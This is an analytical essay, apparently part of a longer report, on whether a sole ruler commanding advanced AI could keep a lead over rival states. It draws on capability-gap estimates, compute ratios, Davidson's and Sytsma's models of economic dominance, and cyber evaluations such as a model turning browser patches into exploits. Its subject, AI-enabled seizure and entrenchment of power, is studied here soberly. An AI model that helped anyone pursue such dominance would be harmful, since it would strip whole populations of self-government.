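| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, many kinds of test | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
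| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five subjects | April 2026 | 8 months |

UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Epoch AI's overall estimate instead rose from about three months in October 2025 to four. Neither set of estimates shows the gap closing steadily.

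CAISI estimates each model's ability from which questions it gets right, much as an examiner might compare students who sat different papers. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The difference is large on hard tasks, but both models get nearly all the easy ones right.

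The choice of tests also explains why some reports say the gap has closed. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI, which included some private tests, found it was eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. In April, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the American lead had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Such a percentage is hard to convert into months or military advantage. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek's model 96% on a mathematics contest, but 78% and 44% on a private programming test.

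A lead depends on the kind of task as much as on its difficulty. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, on its release in July, beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed them at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser's code, it never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so with 20 of the flaws on average. The hacking results are the relevant ones for a ruler who fears that foreigners will break into automated forces.

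In late 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a journalist's estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, as the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies made distillation harder. On an index by the company Artificial Analysis, the best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47.

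All these figures probably understate the American lead somewhat, because they count from the day a company releases a model. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

### How much of the gap comes from computing power

The American lead over China is shorter than one would expect from the difference in computing power alone. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation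 shortens this lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so the lead depends on the ratio between the two sides. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth about three and a quarter:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio)

A ruler whose advantage fell from sixteenfold to eightfold would therefore lose only about three months of lead, so a lead in computing power is fairly durable. The estimate of copying is uncertain, however. Segal's figures for May 2025, which count whole countries and not only the top laboratories, give a ratio of five to one. With that ratio, the formula would predict a lead of seven and a half months, almost the gap that Epoch measured, and copying would then have contributed very little.

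If IFP is right, a ruler of the United States who closed every channel of copying could stretch the lead from about seven months to 13 or 14, which is probably the most that secrecy could do at today's pace. ChinaTalk thinks partial secrecy would also work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, so their distance from the best American AI might hardly change.

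China would need chips to close the rest of the gap. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's next AI chip does about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's newest. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less to spend on catching up. But a ruler of the United States would not control all the sources of the American advantage, because most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from a Dutch company.

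### What earlier weapons suggest

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires of an armed force. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and only a few navies ever mastered them. Britain finished the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet only Britain, Japan and the United States had large carrier forces in the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation, so a rich state that wants them can usually get them.

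Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, although it had access to foreign suppliers and its hackers had stolen large amounts of data on American aircraft. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that plans alone are not enough to copy it. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of the engineers and companies that built earlier versions.

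A ruler's lead in AI models should be much shorter than the lead in hardware, because a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough hardware, even if the thief has no idea how it was trained. Chips and data centres are more like the F-22 fighter jet, and advanced robots would be too. Anyone who stole the F-22's plans still had to learn to make its engines, so a lead in this kind of hardware could last for decades.

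Horowitz's second obstacle, the need to reorganise, may favour a sole ruler, who has no officers left to resist the change. Rivals with human armies might have equally good AI and still be slow to turn it into force. But other sole rulers would not face this delay, and a government that felt seriously threatened might overrule its officers.

All of this evidence comes from cases where people did the copying. AI that is good at engineering might make complex weapons easier to copy, which would weaken Gilli and Gilli's argument when a ruler most wanted to rely on it.

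### When the leader's research speeds up

A few months' lead could become far more valuable if AI made research much faster. Suppose two rivals progress at the same speed, with one four months ahead. The leader's AI then starts to do research ten times as fast, while the follower continues at the old speed.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in ordinary months of progress |
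|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 44 | 4 | 40 |

After four months the follower reaches the level at which the leader's research took off, and speeds up too. From then on both make ten months of ordinary progress each month, so the follower stays four calendar months behind, a gap of 40 months of ordinary progress. On Epoch's index, where the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, 40 months of progress is about 47 points. GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, are only 33 points apart.

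Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a leader could pull far ahead of its rivals even if AI speeds up progress over years rather than days. People who expect such a soft takeoff often assume that leaks, spying and imitation will keep spreading the leader's discoveries, but Kokotajlo argues that these happen at human speed. Copying a new product means obtaining it, taking it apart, working out how it was made and setting up a production line. If that takes a year now, it may still take about a year when the leader's research runs a hundred times faster, and by then the product would be long out of date. He also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets that human employees hold today.

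The main reply to Kokotajlo's argument is that the follower would have AI too. If AI can design a product from nothing a hundred times faster, it ought to be able to copy one at least as quickly, since it can learn from the finished product. The argument is therefore strongest when the follower has no advanced AI of its own and much weaker when the follower is a few months behind. Even then, the follower would be slow at first, because its AI would date from before the leader's speed-up, but it might not have to wait the full four months. In the example, a follower that could rent or steal the leader's AI after two months would end up 22 units behind instead of 40.

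The lead also lasts only if the speed-up continues. Suppose the leader's research falls back to its ordinary pace after eight months because the easy discoveries have run out. The leader is then at level 84 and the follower at 44. The follower, still moving ten units a month, reaches 84 four months later, when the leader is at 88, so the gap is back to four ordinary months. A ruler who had gained an advantage worth 40 ordinary months would have only a short time to use it.

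Kokotajlo thinks that over the past century an army with weapons twenty years ahead of its enemy's, or perhaps forty, would arguably have had a decisive advantage. For a four-month lead to match twenty years of progress, research would have to run 60 times faster. A seven-month lead would require a speedup of about 34 times, and the 13-month lead that secrecy might give would require about 18 times. Weapons research would have to speed up as well as AI research, and weapons also need factories and field tests.

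Nothing in the public record of 2026 comes near these speeds. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. A tenfold speed-up should bend that line sharply upward. This evidence is inconclusive because laboratories keep their newest models secret for a while, and because AI may already be speeding up research while the problems get harder, which would leave the line straight. A speed-up could also come later without much warning, since AI research is largely software work, where AI has become most useful. For now, though, a month in the published figures still represents a month of progress at the ordinary pace.

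Progress at the frontier has sped up once. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the frontier has advanced at 14 points a year, against 6 for models that do not reason. OpenAI did not pull far ahead, as it should have if speed-ups were easy to keep secret. Several laboratories soon had reasoning models of their own, and by February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had one that briefly matched the best American system. This is only one case, and it involved a product on sale to the public, but it supports those who expect rivals to reach the same speed soon after the leader.

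### Keeping a monopoly for years

Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so a ruler of that country could reasonably hope to stay ahead for years. But this lead would fall far short of a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, because rivals would match each new capability after perhaps half a year, or a little over a year with complete secrecy. China has been between four and fourteen months behind, so the ruler could not count on the average lead.

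A ruler who needs a monopoly may not get one from a six-month lead, because at today's pace AI that old can often resist the newest AI. This is especially true in defence, where a rival can make up for slightly worse software with nuclear weapons or more machines. Older AI may even be good enough to attack. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six or seven months behind at hacking, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. A ruler with the best AI in the world would be exposed in the same way if the automated forces were slow to receive software updates.

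To hold a monopoly for ten or twenty years, the ruler would need either research that kept accelerating, so that rivals always caught up a few months too late, or a way to stop rivals' research altogether during the months when the lead was large enough to do so. The first depends on AI never reaching a limit where rivals could catch up. The second means attacking rivals or taking away their chips.

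The sole ruler of a country that is behind in AI has the opposite interest. President Maren governs with a model that a foreign company published, and her police and soldiers improve each time somebody abroad releases a new one. The copying that would prevent an American or Chinese ruler from monopolising AI worldwide would help her keep her national monopoly. If the leading countries stopped publishing and selling their models, she would have to keep using the one she has. It could still control her own people, but each year it would be less able to keep out intruders whose AI had improved.

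## Whether a ruler of the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world

A sole ruler might start with a national monopoly on advanced AI and end up with a worldwide one. In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought warned that very rapid AI development might make one country dominant over all the others, and that the leaders of a successful coup there could ultimately take control of the rest of the world. The United States now leads in AI, and Forethought thinks China could lead later.

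Tom Davidson, who co-wrote that report, worked out an economic version of the idea four months later in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asked whether the leading country could grow so much faster than the others that it would produce nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative. They apply only to a country that leads in AI, so President Maren's country, with ten million people and a year-old model, would be among those left behind.

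### Growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson thinks advanced AI could end this pattern. A rich country today cannot quickly turn its extra output into extra workers, because children take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots did the work, the country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He illustrates this with the equation

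Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and its rival with 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's yearly growth | Leader's share of the total |
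|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 3.3% | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 98% |

Very little changes in the first twenty years, and most of the change comes in the last ten. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument only requires output to grow very fast for a while, doubling every couple of years. He thinks it could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

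A lead in output can also be expressed as a lead in time. An economy 50% larger than its rival, with both growing at 3% a year, is about 14 years ahead. If the rival follows the same path, it stays 14 years behind. But once both economies are doubling every two years, 14 years contains seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. If output doubled every month, a lead of only seven months would produce the same ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this argument briefly, treating the leader as a group further along the same curve.

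The equation leaves out trade and copying, though, both of which would help the rival. Davidson spends much of the essay on what happens when he includes them.

### Getting more than half of the world's output

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If all the other countries had advanced AI and traded among themselves, their combined economy, with the remaining 75%, would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

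He finds it plausible that the United States could use its lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold gain would raise the ratio of American output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72% of world output. The same gain would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

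Britain is a weak precedent for a country outgrowing the rest of the world, because its gain took four centuries. The United States would need a smaller gain, since tripling its output relative to other countries would bring it to half of world output. But it would need to do this while it was still ahead in AI.

Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, so losing even Australia, which produces 1.5%, would leave the group with 49%. A sole ruler could hardly count on keeping all of these allies, since some would probably leave an alliance led by a person who had just overthrown American democracy. A coup could therefore give the ruler more control over the American economy while making it harder to assemble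 the majority the argument requires.

The leading country might also depend on foreign goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards, and it would soon recover if its economy doubled every year. He thinks a gradual separation or a trade deal on American terms is more likely, because other countries would know the United States could manage without them.

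This works only if everyone loses about equally. Suppose the United States produces 60 units and the rest of the world produces 40. If both fall to a third, they produce 20 and 13, and the American share is still 60%. If the rest of the world loses only half, it also produces 20, and the United States no longer has a majority. The rest of the world would still have the Dutch chipmaking machines and the Taiwanese chip factories, so it might well lose less. A ruler with no voters to answer to could accept such a loss more easily than an elected government, but the loss would also slow the building of the machines that kept the ruler in power.

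Davidson also raises an objection about precedent. Imagine a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away. This last reply fits one-person rule well, since nobody inside the country could split off. But the ruler's allies, having helped a dictator outgrow everyone else, would have good reason to expect to be left behind next.

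### Stopping other countries from copying

Davidson is least certain about the effect of copying technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed, while a country at the frontier has to discover new ones itself.

He expects advanced AI to spread abroad by default because selling it there would be very profitable. The United States would have an enormous supply of machine thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, showing workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation and the government could tax what they produced. If several American companies competed for the work, German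 firms might keep most of the profit.

To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales. Those sales make the United States richer, but other countries also get richer from them and learn how to make the products. An elected government would face resistance from companies losing business to Chinese competitors and from voters who did not want to make themselves and friendly democracies poorer.

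Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks an alliance of the United States and its partners is the most likely to do so, by extending existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. But a small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it. Such a group might want dominance for its own sake, and it could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, so no company could defy an export ban.

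One-person rule would therefore remove an important obstacle to outgrowing the world, but the export ban would create another. Countries that could not buy American AI would turn to China's, which has lately been about seven months behind, and they would have more reason to trade with China and with one another. The ban would thus help create the rival bloc with 75% of world output.

The ruler would have to outgrow the rest of the world before other countries' AI caught up. Suppose those countries' output barely grows until their AI is as good as American AI is now. To go from a quarter of world output to half during a seven-month lead, the American economy would have to triple, which means doubling about every four and a half months. If complete secrecy stretched the lead to 13 months, the economy would have to double about every eight months. Davidson estimates that shortly after AI can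 do everything people can, the number of factories and machines would double in about a year. At that rate, the United States would still have well under half of world output when the others caught up.

Davidson did a similar calculation for a single company, which is relevant because the head of a leading AI company might be the person who took over. The world's factories, machines and buildings are worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of them and had nine months to overtake everyone else would need its machines to double every month:

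$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

With a doubling time of a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson said he would bet against monthly doubling so early. He later added that he should have considered how much more capable AI would be after improving itself for some time, which makes fast doubling more plausible. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI improves before anyone builds robots in large numbers.

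Once there was no new technology left to discover, rivals might still catch up with a country that had got far ahead. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Space offers far more energy than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country with 90% of world output might be able to claim 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, and it could then keep that share without better technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with only 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of these resources. Claiming them would mostly help a ruler hold power indefinitely, since the country would already need to be far ahead to do it.

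### A model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's equation assumes that a larger economy grows faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma instead asks when a lead grows and when rivals close it. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful amount of time, whatever policies it adopts. This can happen without a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

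Sytsma's model has two competitors, a leader and a follower, and it tracks three gaps between them:

- **x**, the technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is
- **z**, the deployment gap: how much more the leader uses AI in its economy
- **h**, the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI

A gap of zero means that the two are equal. The leader begins with a temporary head start. After it fades, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

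change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

where y is the gap in income, meaning output per person. The Greek letters measure how strongly each thing affects the others. β is how much the leader's AI improves from being in wide use, because use produces data and experience. ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. μ is how much extra income goes into extra hardware. The three λs show what each gap does by itself. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks, as a technology gap does when rivals copy. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which is an intelligence explosion.

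Even when copying shrinks the technology gap and λx is negative, the lead can feed on itself if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close by 20% a year if they did not affect each other. Then λx and λz are both −0.2, and their product is 0.04. The leader's advantage grows if the product of β and ρ, which measure how strongly each gap widens the other, is greater than that. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the advantage fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and it grows. In that case, with both gaps at 1, each loses 0.2 a year to copying and other pressures and gains 0.3 from the other gap. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. A leader can keep pulling ahead this way even though rivals are constantly copying.

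Hardware can produce a similar loop. A leader that lacks the chips and electricity to run all the AI it could use can spread AI only as fast as it builds data centres. This slows the leader at first. But if it spends its extra income on more data centres, it can run more AI, which improves the AI and raises its income again. A poorer follower then cannot match the leader's hardware. In the simplest version, this happens when β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

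Sytsma's loops suggest two ways a sole ruler might do better than a democracy. The ruler could order every office and factory to use AI, which would widen the deployment gap, and could put far more of the national income into data centres. The top of Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending 10% of national output a year on AI infrastructure, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation. But that would leave less money for the ruler's other needs, including paying anyone whose loyalty still mattered.

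### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows what these numbers would be for AI that does not exist yet, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering twenty years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He also varied the leader's head start, from three months to two years, and how quickly investment responds to better technology, which gave eight combinations.

| Result after 20 years | Share of simulations, depending on the combination |
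|---|---|
| The leader's advantage fades | 20% to 24% |
| It feeds on itself, but the income gap is less than a hundredfold | 16% to 38% |
| The leader has at least a hundred times the follower's income | 39% to 62% |

A hundredfold gap after twenty years means the leader has grown about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year. If such a leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. In the middle group of simulations, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years, though the gap was still widening.

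A longer head start mostly made extreme results more common. When investment responded quickly, the leader reached a hundredfold gap in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and in 62% with a two-year one. The share of simulations in which the lead faded hardly changed. Feedback loops determine whether an advantage keeps growing, and a longer head start only gives them a larger initial advantage to amplify.

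Of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Of the 82 without one, 80 reached the gap through the hardware loop and only two through the flywheel alone, because leaders that spread AI through their economies usually ran short of hardware. In Sytsma's newsletter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the typical time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

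Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In the strong version of what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricted the leader's chips, supplies and research. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting while the gap was still small raised the 12% to about 25%. A milder policy, which tried to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, prevented a hundredfold gap in fewer than 1% of the cases with an intelligence explosion. If these results are roughly right, countries that wait until a ruler's economic lead is obvious will usually be too late.

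### Why the shares are not probabilities

The percentages in Sytsma's table depend mostly on the range he chose for λx, so they don't show that the leading AI country has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rivals. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Positive values make up 0.50 of its 0.80 width, so he assumed in about 62% of the simulations that AI progress feeds on itself. A positive λx also automatically meets the condition for a widening gap, because it makes λx × λz negative, and β × ρ cannot be negative.

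His results can be used more fairly by asking what they imply for someone with a different view about λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these reached a hundredfold gap, or 78%. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Combining the two rates gives the following:

| Assumed chance that AI progress feeds on itself | Resulting chance of a hundredfold gap |
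|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

So the model's results on economic dominance depend mostly on what one believes about intelligence explosions. Still, the large difference between the top and bottom of the table shows that the other loops seldom lead to extreme dominance within twenty years. Sytsma says that the simulations are not forecasts.

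The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma derived it from estimates that automating AI research could make AI software improve three to six times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy the advances. The result is the yearly increase in the technology gap, but λx is that increase divided by the gap's present size. The two are equal only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good, so there is no particular reason to treat 0.50 as the limit.

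Sytsma's other ranges favour the leader too. With a negative λx and plentiful hardware, the product λx × λz, which represents the forces that close the gap, is at most 0.11. β and ρ each range from 0 to 1, so β × ρ averages 0.25. Sytsma had no data on β or ρ and chose ranges that cover every possibility, which is reasonable for exploring a model but also explains why shrinking gaps were uncommon.

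Denial rarely succeeds during an intelligence explosion partly because he assumed its effect would be weak. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a positive λx negative only if λx starts below 0.06, as about one in eight of the positive values did. Rivals could have a far larger effect by destroying a ruler's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to. The 12% success rate covers measures such as export controls, not war.

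The model also has only two competitors, with no trade in goods, alliances or third countries, so it leaves out Davidson's main requirement, that the leader be larger than everyone else combined. The hundredfold gap is in income per person, so its effect on world output depends on population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If Americans were a hundred times as rich as everyone else, the United States would produce about 81% of world output. That is about four times the output of the rest of the world combined, rather than a hundred times, but it would probably be enough to outgrow the rest by Davidson's reasoning.

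China had better prospects in another simulation. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) compares the American and Chinese economies when AI either helps workers or produces things independently. The United States kept a stable lead when AI helped workers. When AI worked independently, growth depended more on the number and capability of AI agents, and China was improving quickly in both. A ruler of the United States might therefore lose ground economically just as AI became good enough to make one-person rule possible.

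The limited evidence on real deployment gaps suggests that other rich countries can use AI about as intensively as the country that makes it. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which covers only one company's products, people in richer countries use Anthropic's AI model Claude much more. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times, although neither has a company at the AI frontier. India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic suggests that this difference could concentrate the benefits of AI in rich countries and reverse the recent narrowing of the gap between rich and poor ones. A ruler who wanted a deployment gap over other rich countries would have to cut off their access.

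### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect growth to speed up much even if AI matches people at all kinds of work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists widely varying estimates. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated that widespread use of AI could make world output 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest boost. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, compared with a historical trend of about 2%.

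These estimates have very different implications for a ruler who needs half of world output. If only the United States got Goldman Sachs's 7% gain, its share would rise from 25% to about 26% in ten years. If that gain recurred every decade, its share would reach half after about 160 years. If the American economy instead grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 2%, its share would reach half in about four and a half years.

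The studies by Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu are about AI that takes over some tasks, so they are better evidence about the next several years than about advanced AI that could replace most workers. But economists also have reasons to doubt that advanced AI would cause rapid growth. Output depends on energy, land, metals, factories and other inputs, and a shortage of any one of them can limit output. Davidson's equation assumes that extra output can buy more of everything that growth requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says that rapid economic growth depends on AI overcoming limits on physical resources, and that it is still doubtful whether AI can produce such rapid change. William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics, tested in 2021 whether computing was about to make growth accelerate without limit, and concluded that this was not near.

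A country that had cut itself off from trade would reach these limits sooner, because it would have to find every metal and make every component at home. Trade would let the ruler's country grow faster, but it would help other countries grow too.

In the main version of his model, Sytsma assumes that AI can do anything a human worker does. He relaxes this assumption in an appendix. There, a gap in the use of AI has less effect on income for as long as human workers still matter, which weakens the loops. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage could still occur, but he did not rerun the 4,000 simulations to see how often.

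### Whether output becomes control

Even if a ruler's country produced nearly everything in the world, the ruler would not automatically govern other countries. Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would respond with force.

High output would give the ruler a large advantage in ordinary weapons. If the ruler's country produced 90% of world output, and every country spent the same share of its output on armed machines of the same quality, the ruler would have nine times as many machines as all the other countries combined. Under Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its numbers, the ruler's forces would be 81 times as strong.

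Nuclear weapons would still protect a rival, as they protect North Korea from the United States, whose economy is by rough estimates about a thousand times as large. Outgrowing a country also does not make it weaker in absolute terms. In the earlier example, the rival's share of output fell from 33% to 2%, but its output nearly doubled, and it could spend the increase on more submarines and missiles.

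The rival might not stay safe forever, because the ruler could spend fifty times as much as it does on finding submarines and shooting down missiles, and might eventually succeed. James Fearon's argument that nuclear states can always hide enough weapons is weaker against an opponent with 98% of the world's output than against one with 25%. Davidson's argument about space would also matter, because a ruler whose country had most of its industry in space would have less to lose from nuclear retaliation, although the country's cities would still be on Earth.

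Controlling other countries does not always require a large share of world output either. Around 1900 Britain produced about 8% of the world's output by Davidson's figures, but governed nearly a quarter of its people. It could do this because many of the places it took had much weaker weapons and states, and because it recruited local soldiers and officials. A ruler with automated forces would not need the local recruits. Such a ruler might therefore take over some poorly defended countries long before outgrowing the rest of the world, and still be unable to take others afterwards.

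A ruler might also gain control without fighting. If one country made most of the world's medicines, machines and AI, other governments might do as it asked in order to keep buying them. They would resemble the weaker dictators who depend on a foreign patron. This influence would be strongest over countries that had stopped making these things themselves, and weakest over those that had refused to buy them. But a ruler who was already blocking exports to prevent copying would have fewer left to threaten to cut off.

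Whichever way it happened, outgrowing the rest of the world would probably take years, as it does in Davidson's example and in most of Sytsma's simulations. Foreign governments could tell from the ruler's factories, power stations and the goods the country no longer imported that its economy was pulling ahead. During those years the ruler would still have only a national monopoly, and rivals with nuclear weapons and AI of their own would know that waiting weakened their position.

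## Whether a ruler can last beside rival AI powers

A sole ruler who has not outgrown the rest of the world, and may never do so, has to coexist with other states that have strong AI. The world is multipolar if several states have AI strong enough that none can dominate the others, and bipolar if there are only two such states.

Whether a one-person state can last beside rival AI powers depends on its size. A sole ruler of the United States or China would govern one of the powers that nobody can dominate. President Maren governs ten million people with a year-old model, so any of those powers could defeat her. She would survive only if none of them thought defeating her was worth the trouble, or if each stopped the others from trying.

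Foreign states could also weaken a regime over decades without attacking it. They might invent things it has to match, or show its officials and future leaders a better way of life to admire.

### Containing a ruler and removing one

A balance of power mostly discourages expansion. If a ruler attacks a neighbour, the other powers have a reason to help the victim, because they could be next. They have much less reason to care what the ruler does at home, and interfering there could start a war with an equal.

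The Cold War often worked this way. In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. American broadcasts had encouraged Eastern Europeans to hope for liberation, but the United States sent no troops, largely because it did not want a war with a nuclear power. The same balance of power kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that Hitler lost power because he tried to expand. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have remained dictator for life if he had followed such a policy. A ruler with similar ambitions and an army of machines would have no generals urging restraint.

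American advice about China mostly concerns containing it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how the United States and China might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. None of its nine recommendations is about replacing China's government. If foreign governments took this approach, a sole ruler of China could expect them to spy on the country's AI research and perhaps sabotage it, but otherwise leave the regime alone.

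CNAS adds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to find valuable tasks that the AI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. If turning AI into power is slow, both countries could have AGI for a long time without either overwhelming the other. A sole ruler of one of them would then be unable to expand but fairly safe from attack.

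### How free neighbours could wear a ruler down

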